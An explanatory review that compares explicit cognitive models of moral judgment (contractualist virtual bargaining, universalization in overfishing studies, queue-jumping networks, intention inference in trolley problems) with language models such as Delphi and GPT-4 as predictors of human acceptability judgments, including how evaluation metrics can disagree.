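# Explicit cognitive models and language models as predictors of human moral judgment in novel cases

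## Moral judgments as something to predict

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge actions right or wrong. Many of its findings describe tendencies. For instance, people object more to a harm that serves as a means to an end than to one that is a side effect. Some cognitive scientists have also written small formulas that predict what proportion of people will call a given action acceptable. Language models, the neural networks trained on text that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also predict this proportion when asked in ordinary words. Experiments can test how well either method predicts people's answers, but its accuracy is hardest to establish for cases unlike those it was built on.

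### From a story to a number

A wealthy stranger offers a man named Hank cash to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the neighbour's house blue. Would it be morally acceptable for Hank to do it?

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) put that question to 360 people online in *When rules are over-ruled*. They varied the story using ten kinds of damage, from painting a mailbox to demolishing the house, and six inducements (five sums between $100 and $1 million, and a threat to kill Hank's son). Each inducement went to a different group of 60 people, who answered yes or no for all ten kinds of damage. The rest of the story stayed the same, so when two versions got clearly different answers, the detail that had changed was the likely cause. A detail that changes people's judgments in this way is a *morally relevant feature*, and the proportion of people who say yes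 to a version is its *acceptability share*. The share generally rose with the size of the offer and fell with the severity of the damage. It was 3.33 percent (two people in 60) for breaking all the neighbour's windows for $100, and 86.67 percent for painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save the son's life.

A share describes a group and can hide how its members differ. In the Hank study, 59.7 percent of respondents rejected every version they saw. A share of 0.30 there reflects a large group that seemed to refuse on principle and others who weighed the details, rather than mild doubt among everyone.

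Other studies apply the same method to other features. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) includes a scenario in which an architect, Noor, renovates a park and temporarily deprives residents of it. In one version the park would otherwise have stayed open, while in another a city mandate would have closed it anyway. Across ten scenarios of this kind, with 20 ratings per item, people judged the act more permissible when the harm would have happened anyway.

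Such stories are few and artificial. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) instead gathered 1,618 real dilemmas, with 51,776 verdicts, from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. These dilemmas are much closer to ordinary life than stories like Hank's, but any two of them differ in dozens of ways, so it is hard to say which difference affected the verdict.

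### Two ways to forecast the answers about Hank

An *explicit model* is one whose variables and formula are written down and have a stated meaning. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, give this one for Hank:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\text{offer} - \beta \cdot \text{comp})}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability that a person finds the act acceptable, *offer* is what the stranger pays, and *comp* is the cost of undoing the damage. The constant β sets how heavily the damage counts against the money, and γ sets how sharply *p* changes with the offer and the damage. When *offer* equals β times *comp*, *p* is one half. It rises towards 1 as the offer grows and falls towards 0 as the damage gets worse.

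The formula is based on *contractualism*, the view that an act is right or wrong according to whether those affected would agree to it. Hank cannot ask his neighbour, but he can imagine the deal they would strike if they could negotiate, which psychologists call *virtual bargaining*. If the money covers what the neighbour would demand, the two would agree and the act is acceptable. To find out what neighbours would demand, Levine and colleagues asked a separate group of 100 people to name a price for each kind of damage. Another form of contractualist thinking is *universalization*, which *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) describes as asking "what if everyone felt at liberty to do that?" and judging the act by how that imagined world turns out.

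Someone has to read the story and enter the two numbers into the formula, and sometimes there is no number to enter. Levine and colleagues dropped the group involving a threat to a child's life from their main statistical analysis because such a threat is not a sum of money, though they report that the result held when they assigned the threat a range of values.

To get a prediction from a language model, a researcher only has to paste in the story, ask the question and record the answer. This is called *zero-shot* prompting if the model is given no worked examples and isn't fitted to the human answers. To get a share for each verdict rather than a single answer, Russo and colleagues asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts on it and counted the replies. Unlike with an explicit cognitive model, the researcher can't point to where the offer is weighed against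 the damage.

A *hybrid model* uses a language model to read the story and fill in the offer and the cost, then computes the judgment with the explicit formula.

### Three senses of "novel"

Writers on both sides say they care about novel (*out-of-distribution*) cases, meaning cases unlike those used to build, fit or train the model. "Novel" can mean at least three things here.

A case may be new only in its wording. For example, Hank might become Maria and the house a boat, while the sums stay the same. These changes don't affect an explicit model's prediction as long as the person entering the numbers understands the story. A language model takes the words as its input, so the new wording might lead it to make errors.

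A case may also combine known features at new values, such as $50,000 for a scratched car. The formula still gives a prediction, which is accurate if the curve has the right shape outside the range of values used to fit it.

The situation may also be of a new kind. For example, someone at the back of a queue for a concert bathroom is about to be sick and goes straight to the front. Nobody has offered anyone money and nothing needs repair, so Hank's formula does not apply. A language model will still produce a verdict, but that is no evidence that people would agree with it.

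Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, ran a similar series of increasingly novel tests for psychology in general. They trained a language model further on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments, then tested it on material those experiments lacked. One test replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another added a third option to a gambling task that had offered two, which changes the structure of the task and so goes a little beyond new values. A further test used logical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data. They did not compare Centaur with an explicit model on that test, because it was unclear how to build one that would carry anything over from unrelated problems. The same difficulty arises with moral judgment, where there is often no explicit model to test on the most interesting kind of novelty.

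Success on familiar cases is weak evidence of success on novel ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a well-known result by Dillion and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.95 between human ratings of 464 scenarios and those of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. All of the scenarios came from earlier psychological studies, so the model's training data, which covered a large part of the internet, may have included some of them or discussions of them. The scenarios also ranged from yelling at a server to serious harm, so a forecaster who could only tell mild wrongs from grave ones would still score well.

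To address the first problem, Russo and colleagues reworded every Reddit post and then discarded any that GPT-4o-mini still recognised as coming from the forum, which left 7.2 percent of them. Rewording guards against remembered text but does less about remembered types of quarrel, of which the forum has thousands. The usual safeguard is a *held-out test*, which uses cases whose human answers played no part in fitting the model. It has the same limit when those cases come from the same collection as the others. For example, hiding the answers for $10,000 and predicting them from those for $1,000 and $100,000 tests the model only on new values.

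Explicit models are open to the same doubt. If people judged Hank by whether total welfare goes up, rather than by whether the neighbour would agree, the acceptability shares should rise and fall in the same way, so a good fit to them cannot separate the two theories. The theories make different predictions once Hank can also give the money to charity, which should appeal to anyone maximising welfare. When Levine and colleagues added this option, in a version where the house belonged to a stranger, 1.8 percent of 163 people chose it as the most acceptable course and 42.3 percent chose paying the owner of the house, a result that a formula based on total welfare would not have predicted.

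### Scores that disagree

Researchers use four main scores, and a model can do well on one while doing badly on another.

*Accuracy* is the proportion of cases in which the forecast falls on the same side of 50 percent as the human majority. *F1* also compares verdicts, but it penalises a model that fails to predict one of them. For the verdict "acceptable", precision is the proportion of the model's "acceptable" answers that match the majority, and recall is the proportion of the majority's "acceptable" cases that the model also labels "acceptable". F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for each verdict, weighted by how common the verdict is. *Correlation* measures how closely forecasts and shares rise and fall together along a straight line, with 1 as a perfect score. *Mean absolute error* is the average size of the gap between forecast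 and share, and lower is better.

If 70 percent of people say yes, forecasts of 100 percent and 65 percent both count as correct because they predict the majority answer, but the first is off by 30 percentage points and the second by 5. The table extends this example to four stories with invented percentages.

| | Observed share | All-or-nothing forecast | Close forecast | Inflated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
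| Story 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Story 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Story 3 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Story 4 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted F1 | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Correlation | | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Each forecast is best by some measure. The all-or-nothing forecast gets every verdict right but is badly wrong about how divided people are. The close forecast is never off by more than 0.15 but gets two verdicts wrong. The inflated forecast ranks the stories perfectly but predicts that all of them will be judged acceptable.

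Real systems can also do well on one measure and poorly on another. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) scored several systems on 148 stories about rule-breaking, including the Hank cases. Always answering "no" was 60.8 percent accurate, because the majority said no in that share of the stories. Its weighted F1 was 46.0, because its F1 for the verdict "acceptable" was zero. The system with the best weighted F1, a language model prompted to reason in steps, reached 64.5, but its mean absolute error was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for always answering "no". On the same stories, Kwon and colleagues later found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, matched the majority verdict 84.3 percent of the time, but its estimates of the shares were off by 0.29 on average.

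Errors that large in models with good accuracy suggest overconfidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models tend to express almost deterministic preferences where human responses are graded. In the Reddit data, GPT models came close to the human share when nearly everyone agreed. When opinion split about evenly, the gap grew to roughly 0.34, and the models often gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time.

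A high correlation can also overstate how closely a model matches human judgment. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a comparison of two OpenAI models with ratings from 940 people. The correlations were high, yet the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of 60 situations. One model used nine distinct scores across all 60 situations, while the average human ratings took 57 different values.

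Mean absolute error is probably the most informative of the four measures for comparing explicit models with language models, because it keeps information that a yes-or-no cutoff discards. But even a perfect model would show some error, because the observed share varies by chance. If opinion in the population is evenly split and 60 people answer, the observed share will differ from the population share by about 0.05 on average, so a gap of that size on a single story is weak evidence that a model is wrong.

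### Predicting a judgment and endorsing it

All of these scores measure how closely a model's predictions match what people said. An accurate model describes its respondents' judgments (in Jin and colleagues' study, those of United States residents) without showing that those judgments are right. This distinction is easy to miss when a system gives verdicts in plain English. Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgments, drew criticism on this point. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, its presentation as a future source of moral judgment blurred the line between describing morality and prescribing it.

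Some studies test models against the right answer rather than the popular one. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, gave language models cases based on Hank's, but wrote the answer key themselves by working out what the affected parties would agree to in an ideal bargain. The two targets can conflict, so a high score on one is little evidence of a high score on the other. When the stranger offered Hank large sums, the share of people who approved rarely exceeded half, even for damage that the money would have repaired many times over. A model that answered "acceptable" in those cases would match the contractualist key but contradict most respondents.

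### Three positions and four questions

Supporters of explicit models think people make moral judgments using a few general procedures, such as imagined bargaining, and that a formula that captures the procedure will also work in new cases. Supporters of language models think moral judgment draws on more considerations than anyone can write down, so a network trained on enough human text and answers will predict it better. Others would combine the two, using the language model to interpret the case and the formula to compute the judgment.

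Explicit cognitive models and language models differ on four questions. The first is how much a model's success depends on access to human answers to similar cases. The second is whether a language model's answers change as people's do when a small edit changes the meaning of an unfamiliar story. The third is whether a model's verdict, when it matches the majority's, rests on the same considerations. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) measures this separately from the verdict. The fourth is who or what should identify the morally relevant features of a case that no theorist designed, since Kwon and colleagues concede that explicit models do not yet exist for most moral situations.

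## The case for explicit models of moral reasoning

People make moral judgments about situations they have never met before. Probably few of the people who judged Hank had ever thought about strangers who pay to have a neighbour's mailbox painted, yet their answers varied systematically with the offer and the damage. Cognitive scientists who build explicit models, including Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Joshua Tenenbaum, Fiery Cushman and Edmond Awad, think this suggests that people use general procedures and don't just recall past verdicts. A few variables could then cover endlessly many cases, because each new case needs only new values.

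These researchers also doubt that the usual ways of giving a machine moral constraints will handle exceptions. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* argues that a general rule written by a programmer will give the wrong answer in some unusual circumstance. If the machine learns from examples instead, a justified exception may look nothing like them.

### Moral judgment as imagined agreement

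Much of this work rests on a psychological version of contractualism. In the Hank study, Levine and colleagues start from the idea that people rely on rules that are good enough most of the time, because working out the best thing to do takes time and information. "Maximise profits" is too general to tell an office worker which printer paper to buy, while a rule about the paper for one client's Tuesday deadline is too specific to use again. Useful rules fall in between, but they eventually have to be applied to cases that nobody foresaw. Levine and colleagues propose that people handle some of these cases by asking whether everyone affected would agree to an exception.

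Philosophers have imagined this agreement in different ways. T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the policy behind an act. John Rawls has people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it, and Jürgen Habermas has them talk until the better argument convinces them. The psychological theory holds that people can simulate an agreement in their heads, and that their culture accepts this as a way of deciding. It doesn't require people to have read these philosophers, or the philosophers to be right. Some cultures may not accept simulated agreement as a way of deciding. Levine and colleagues suggest that in societies with little trust, people may care more about following the letter of a rule.

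This approach appeals to model builders because it turns a moral question into a factual one. Whether Hank's neighbour would take the deal depends on what the neighbour wants and what Hank can offer, and a researcher can estimate both.

### Universalization and the overfishing experiments

Many people feel they ought to vote, although one vote almost never decides a national election. When asked why, they tend to say something like "imagine if everybody stayed at home". Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) expressed this reasoning as a formula in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*.

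They tested it on what they call threshold problems, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In their main story, 20 people on vacation fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. The fish population can survive if a few people use the hook, but it dies out if more than a certain number do. One of the vacationers, John, wants to use it.

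Taken literally, "what if everybody did that?" condemns too much. It would be wrong to become a dentist, since a society made up entirely of dentists would collapse. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that people imagine everyone *feeling free* to do the act. Everyone is already free to become a dentist, and no harm comes of it because few people want to. The number that matters is how many people would do the act if they thought it was allowed. The researchers call these people interested parties. The formula is

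$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau(U(0) - U(n)) + \beta}}$$

Here *n* is the number of interested parties, *U(n)* is how well things go for the whole group if all of them act, and *U(0)* is how well things go if nobody does. The constant τ sets how strongly the difference between these two imagined worlds affects the judgment. The constant β sets which way people lean when the two worlds are equally good: towards "acceptable" if it is negative and towards "unacceptable" if it is positive. (It is unrelated to the β in Hank's formula, which weighs damage against money.)

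Suppose, for illustration, that τ is 0.5, β is −1 and *U(0)* is 10, and that eight people want the new hook. In a lake that can take eight hooks, *U(8)* is also 10. The exponent is 0.5 × 0 − 1 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.73. In a smaller lake, eight hooks wipe out the fish, so *U(8)* drops to 2 while the other values stay the same. The exponent is now 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3, and the probability is 0.05.

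Levine and colleagues wrote their stories so that rival theories would predict different judgments. In every version, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so he does no actual damage by using it. Someone who looks only at actual consequences should therefore approve, however many other people want to use the hook. That number should also make no difference to someone who only applies existing rules, since the town has no rule about hooks.

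In one experiment, 608 people read about the lake or a similar setting, such as a wood with mushrooms to gather. When no one else was interested, 76 percent found John's act acceptable. When all 19 others were interested but had held back because they feared depleting the supply, 44 percent did.

Another possible explanation for that result is that readers who see 19 people hold back infer that the town has an unspoken norm against the hook, and object to John's breaking it. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 250 people. In both versions, the other vacationers abstained because they were attached to traditional fishing, and only the lake differed. John's use of the hook was approved by 93 percent of people when the lake could support any number of hooks, but by only 51 percent when more than five would destroy the fish population. An unspoken norm would have affected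 both versions equally. The researchers had publicly preregistered both experiments, so these results are better evidence for the theory than a curve fitted to answers already collected.

A further experiment tested whose welfare belongs in *U*. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it, though his own business would not suffer. On some readings of Immanuel Kant, an act is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everybody did it. John's act passes that test, but acceptance fell from 71 percent when nobody else was interested in using the oil to 42 percent when everybody was. People seem to count the welfare of everyone who uses the lake.

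To fit the formula, Levine and colleagues asked 350 people about six numbers of interested parties, from 0 to 19. Some read about a lake that collapsed at seven hooks and others about one that collapsed at 13. Acceptance fell most steeply where the number of interested parties passed the lake's limit. A separate group rated how much better or worse off the fishermen would be with various numbers of hooks in use, and the researchers used the average ratings as *U(n)*. The formula used the same two constants for both lakes. It fit better with these ratings than with an idealised curve that stays flat and then drops at the limit. The Akaike information criterion, a measure of misfit, was 609 with the ratings and 621 with the curve.

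The formula's main failure is that it describes only a minority of people. Of the 350 participants, 55 percent approved of John's act regardless of the number of interested parties, and 18 percent disapproved regardless. Levine and colleagues fitted the formula only to the remaining 27 percent, or about 95 people. It does not predict the sizes of the other two groups, which largely determine the share of people who find the act acceptable. If the minority's probability of approving fell from 0.73 to 0.05, as in the illustration, the share for the whole sample would fall only from about 0.75 to 0.56. The researchers also excluded 350 other recruits who failed control questions, so the results describe people who understood the story and accepted its premises.

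Experiments with children gave similarly mixed results. In one story, a boy named Jimmy wants to take a stone for his collection from a path that other children use. Among 185 children aged four to 11, fewer said this was "okay" in the first story they heard if every child in it wanted a stone than if only Jimmy did. This is evidence against the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's view that such reasoning requires training in moral theory. But 79 percent of the children who heard two stories gave the same answer to both.

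### Virtual bargaining with Hank's neighbour

The negotiation itself is easier to imagine when only two people are involved. Virtual bargaining comes from research on games in which players must coordinate without talking. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both choose B, they get 1 and 11, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Once both have made the same choice, neither gains by switching alone, so standard game theory does not determine which choice they will settle on. But if they could talk, the first player would never agree to B. Both can work this out without talking and choose A.

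In *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to Hank's case and proposed the formula given earlier, which compares *offer* with β times *comp*. They set *comp* at the 90th percentile of the sums that their separate group of 100 people named for each kind of damage, on the assumption that a cautious judge picks a figure high enough to satisfy almost any neighbour. The constant β allows for harms beyond the damage itself, such as inconvenience or a soured friendship.

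Suppose γ is 0.002, β is 2 and *comp* is $500, so that acceptance reaches one half when the deal is worth $1,000. For an offer of $100, the exponent is −0.002 × (100 − 1,000) = 1.8, so acceptance is 0.14. For an offer of $2,000, the exponent is −2 and acceptance is 0.88.

Some of the best evidence for bargaining comes from what people think Hank owes afterwards. In a 2018 experiment with 151 people, one group read that Hank would get $1 million for painting his neighbour's house. Their most common answer was that he should accept and share the money. Many favoured an even split, and many others favoured $5,000, roughly the cost of repainting. A second group read that the payment was for painting Hank's own house, and few of them thought he should give the neighbour anything. A third group read that painters had painted the neighbour's house by mistake, while Hank happened to receive $1 million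 from a stranger. Here the neighbour suffered the same harm but had no part in any deal. Many still wanted Hank to help, but almost nobody suggested an even split.

Levine and colleagues tested this more closely in the larger 2024 study. If people imagine a bargain, their answers about what Hank owes should cluster at half the money, at the cost of the damage, and at the whole offer when it is too small to cover that cost. The answers formed all three clusters. The version with the charity option also tested whether sympathy could explain the payments. In that version, Steve owned the house, and Hank had just read about Carol, whose house was painted by mistake. If sympathy explained the payments, people should have favoured Steve and Carol about equally. But 86 of the 163 people wanted Hank to give money to Steve, and only 17 wanted him to give any to Carol.

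People were more likely to accept the money and share it when the story described the neighbour as reasonable than when it described him as stubborn and very protective of his house. A first run with 145 people was inconclusive, but a second with 582 showed a clear difference. This is good evidence that people imagine a particular person's answer, but it complicates the claim that a new case needs only new values, because the price of painting a house blue depends on who lives there.

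The formula has done less well than the theory behind it. With the illustrative constants above, it predicts an acceptance probability above 0.99 for any offer over $3,500, but the 2018 paper reported that actual acceptance seemed to stop rising at around 60 percent. In the 2024 study, the researchers instead fitted a linear regression that predicts the log odds of acceptance, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), from the logarithms of the offer and of the compensation demanded. Both mattered, with coefficients of 0.136 for the offer and −0.212 for the compensation. Taken at face value, these coefficients mean that when the neighbour would demand ten times as much, the offer has to be about 36 times as large to keep acceptance level. Ten times should be enough if people were simply checking whether the money covers the neighbour's price, so they seem to give the damage more weight than its price alone.

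The people who refused every offer may be following a strict rule about property. But Levine and colleagues point out that they may also be bargaining with a neighbour they imagine as furious and impossible to compensate. Researchers could test this by telling them that the neighbour would gladly take the money but can't be reached. Only those who had imagined a furious neighbour should then change their minds.

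The wording of the question matters too. In a small 2018 experiment, Levine and colleagues let 24 people answer in their own words. Asked what Hank should do, 74 percent said he should accept, but only 43 percent said he had an ethical way to do so. One wrote, "It's not ethical but who cares it's a million dollars". A model fitted to the answers to one of these questions would predict the answers to the other poorly.

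Another difficulty for Hank's formula comes from a later test in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, in which Wu, Ren and colleagues had Hank consider painting ten neighbours' front doors for either $50,000 or $5 million. Both sums are far more than the neighbours would demand, so the formula should be close to its ceiling in either case. But average acceptability rose from 4.4 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale for the larger sum. Wu and colleagues think that people put more effort into a judgment when the stakes are higher, which the formula leaves out. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, have since begun work on a probabilistic model of bargaining.

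### Queue-jumping and the purpose of a line

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* examines a more familiar situation than Hank's, waiting in line. Awad, Levine and colleagues asked 301 people about 25 reasons for skipping a line at a deli, an airport security check or a bathroom. A customer who has dropped his spoon can probably ask for another without waiting in line, but one who wants a second soda probably has to wait, even if serving him would take no longer.

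People must consider more than a line's purpose when they judge whether someone may skip it. The deli's line decides who gets to buy things first, and someone who wants a clean spoon isn't buying anything. The researchers recorded whether the person in each case wanted the line's "main service", which they took to be a purchase at the deli, screening at the airport and the toilet in the bathroom. If only purpose mattered, nearly everyone should have approved of some cases and nearly no one of the rest. Instead, acceptance varied by degrees.

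To find out what these were, the researchers had the same people rate each case on seven scales. Five covered the effects on the queue-jumper, on the people at the front, middle and end of the line, and on everyone in line combined. On the sixth, participants rated how often such a situation comes up. On the seventh, they rated how well or badly things would go if everyone in that situation skipped the line, which is the universalization question from the lake applied to an existing rule. Ratings on this last scale correlated most strongly with the verdicts. Rating the cases before judging them did not detectably change the verdicts.

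The researchers then drew these influences as a preference network, which computer scientists use to store preferences that depend on circumstances, such as "red wine over white if the meal includes meat". Awad and colleagues added two layers and called the result a SEP-net (for scenarios, evaluation and preferences). The top layer holds facts about the scenario, such as the place and the reason for skipping. These facts feed into the evaluations, which are estimates of who gains and who loses. The bottom layer is a table that gives the preferred verdict for each combination of values. For the dropped spoon, the estimates might be that each person in line loses a few seconds and that little would change if everyone who dropped a spoon did the same. The table would then return "acceptable".

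In the model, a direct link from the place to the verdict allows for snap judgments. The researchers included it because verdicts at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom. The verdict depended on how jumping the queue affected other people, but the benefit to the queue-jumper had no detectable effect.

This is the least developed of the four models as a predictor. The researchers used significance tests to decide which links to draw, but did not report how accurately the finished network predicts people's answers. They say they want to predict graded judgments, but the table only ranks "acceptable" above or below "unacceptable", without giving a proportion. The model also includes only the 25 reasons in the study, so if a new case involved a different reason, someone would have to add it by hand and estimate its effects. The researchers acknowledge that even the purpose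 of a line is open to dispute. If the deli's line is for anything the cashier hands over, for example, the spoon and the soda belong in the same category.

The idea that people universalize about queues has held up better than the network. A follow-up paper, *When It Is Not Out of Line to Get Out of Line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2023), examined the roles of universalization and reasoning about outcomes in judgments of rule-breaking. In the Hank study, Levine and colleagues cite this paper and the original queue experiment as part of the growing evidence that people universalize when deciding whether they may break a rule.

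### Working out what someone intended

Hank's formula and the lake formula depend on what an act does, or would do if others copied it. People also care why someone acted. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues modelled this concern with trolley problems in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015). In the basic problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man.

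The model starts from a diagram of the choice. Some points stand for decisions (throw the switch or not), some for events (which track the trolley takes, whom it hits) and some for how much the bystander values each result. Arrows show what causes what. The model uses the diagram to compute the bystander's best plan and the outcome she can expect.

The model works out which parts of that outcome she intended by deleting one part of the diagram at a time and recalculating the plan. If it deletes the man on the side track, she still throws the switch, so his death is a side effect. If it deletes the five people, she has no reason to throw the switch, so she intended to save them. In another version, the side track loops back, and the trolley will reach the five unless the man's body stops it. Her plan no longer works without the collision, so the model counts hitting him as intended, though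 not killing him. Earlier studies had found that people judge throwing the switch less permissible in the loop version, and this difference in intention could explain why.

An observer, however, does not know what the bystander values and has to infer it from her choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten of 100 possible bystanders want as many deaths as possible and the other 90 want to save lives. With five people on the main track and one on the side track, the 90 throw the switch and the ten leave it alone, so someone who throws it almost certainly meant well. If there is instead one person on the main track and five on the side track, the ten murderous bystanders throw the switch, along with perhaps five others who have misread the situation. The chance that someone who throws it meant harm is then ten in 15, or 0.67.

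The predicted permissibility is a weighted average:

$$\text{per} = w \cdot \text{per}_{\text{intention}} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{per}_{\text{utility}}$$

The first term falls as the inferred chance of harmful intent rises, and the second rises with the number of lives saved minus the number lost. Both use an S-shaped curve like the one in Hank's formula. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set *w*, the weight on intention, at 0.8. With their constants and the invented bystanders, throwing the switch to save five and kill one scores 0.87, and throwing it to save one and kill five scores 0.10.

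They tested the model on 100 people and 11 arrangements of the side-track story. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or the bystander's brother. People found the act more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer, and they objected more to killing the brother than to killing a stranger. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the same 11 arrangements were used to set the constants. The constants at least have plain meanings. One is the chance that the bystander follows a norm of putting loved ones first (0.55), and another is how many strangers a brother is worth to a bystander who follows it (30). But no arrangement set more than five strangers against the brother, so it would be hard to tell from the data whether the value is 30 or 20.

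The model also makes a prediction for a more unusual layout, with one person on the main track, five on the side track, and a second switch that can divert the trolley from the side track onto an empty one before it reaches the five. Throwing the first switch looks terrible on its own because it sends the trolley towards more people. The model treats both switches as one plan to save everybody, so it predicts that people will approve of throwing the first. An explicit model can therefore make predictions for a new arrangement of causes as well as for new values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expected people's judgments to match this prediction but left the experiment for later.

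### One family of cases each

The standing objection to this work is that each model covers one family of cases and needs its inputs supplied by hand. Hank's formula does not apply to trolley problems, and the fishing formula applies to a dropped spoon only after someone works out what would happen if everyone felt free to fetch a new one. Kwon and colleagues, who include Tenenbaum and Levine, themselves point out that these models cannot take a story as input and need a formal description of the problem. Writing that description may be the hardest part. A researcher who has reduced a story about a lake to how many people want to use the hook and how many hooks the lake can support has already done much of the moral thinking.

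The narrowness is deliberate, which partly answers the objection. Levine and colleagues chose threshold problems because universalization and rival theories make different predictions about them, and they never claimed that people universalize about everything. In the first experiment of the fishing study, 130 people read about various wrongs and said which explanations of the wrongness they found convincing. For threshold problems, 77 percent of responses endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" and 20 percent endorsed "that harmed someone". For acts such as hitting a person, 52 percent endorsed the first and 90 percent the second. If people use different reasoning for different cases, a set of specialised models may describe how they think fairly accurately.

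The more ambitious reply is that the specialised models belong to one theory. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman, takes agreement among everyone affected as the ideal. Negotiating every small decision would take far too long, so people use quicker methods, such as following a rule or weighing consequences, that usually come close to what they would have agreed on. Universalization also fits the theory. A person can imagine negotiating with one neighbour but not with a whole town, and asking what would happen if everyone felt free to act may be a manageable substitute.

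This would explain why people can judge cases they have never seen, but it is far from a formula that predicts their answers. A researcher applying it has to know which method people will use for a given case, and Levine and colleagues say in the Hank study that this problem has no straightforward solution. The fishing experiments do not confirm the link to agreement, since people who only added up everyone's welfare would have given the same answers.

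Kwon and colleagues propose hybrid models, in which a language model supplies the inputs instead of a person. A hybrid still needs a formula, and nobody had written a formula for one of the three rules they studied, a summer camp's ban on cannonballing into the pool.

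## The case for language models

A language model doesn't need a separate formula for each kind of case. It will answer a question about a camper who jumps into the pool to reach a drowning child, about the queue for a concert bathroom, or about any other case that can be described in words. A predictor that is moderately accurate across all cases may be more useful than a very accurate one that covers only a few kinds, such as those involving lakes or neighbours' houses.

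Language models also don't require a theorist to decide in advance what matters. The text these models learn from contains far more reasons for skipping a line than the 25 in the queue study's network.

A language model should also keep benefiting from more data for longer than Hank's formula. The formula has two constants, and once there are enough answers to settle their values, further answers cannot improve it. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and may keep improving after millions of answers.

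### Delphi and its moral textbook

Delphi was an early large-scale attempt to put these arguments into practice. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for training it on examples instead of programming it with principles. The first is that machines struggle to apply abstract rules when they conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. The second is that starting from many people's judgments, instead of from principles the researchers choose, can keep more of the researchers' own values out of the system. The paper traces the idea to John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that a philosopher could collect people's judgments of many cases and look for the patterns behind them. Sydney Levine, who helped build several of the explicit models described above, also worked on Delphi.

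Jiang and colleagues merged four existing collections into a training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds 1.7 million judgments. About 1.2 million are descriptions of actions, each with a label (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short comment such as "it's rude". The rest are statements to agree or disagree with. People gave fewer opinions than the total suggests, because the researchers produced some items by rewriting others. For example, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and marked the new version as wrong. They then used the dataset to train an 11-billion-parameter network that had already learned from general text and common-sense questions.

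On 1,000 held-out examples, human raters accepted 92.8 percent of Delphi's answers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 60.2 percent when asked directly and 82.8 percent when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent without examples. Delphi had an advantage because it was trained on the same collection that supplied the test. GPT-3 gained more than 22 points from a few worked examples, which suggests that part of the gap arose because the direct prompt didn't show what sort of answer the test required.

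Jiang and colleagues also tested how the training data affected Delphi's accuracy. With 0.1 percent of the training examples, or roughly 1,700, Delphi was already 86.9 percent accurate, and the full set raised that to 93.2 percent. A thousand times as much data therefore cut the errors by about half. More varied examples improved accuracy with less data. A model trained only on simple actions such as "speaking" reached 87.1 percent, while one trained on a mixture that included phrases such as "speaking loudly in a library" reached 89.7 percent with a seventh of the data. A larger base network also did better than a smaller one.

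The most relevant test for novel cases used 259 situations that researchers wrote by adding details to simple actions. Delphi's verdict on killing a bear was "it's wrong". The verdict changed to "it's okay" when the purpose was to save a child, but was "it's wrong" again when the purpose was to please a child. In all 259 situations, the added details moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's judgments. Agreement fell to 74.5 percent when the size of the shift also had to match. These cases combine familiar elements in new ways, and no explicit model in the previous section could have taken more than a few of them as input.

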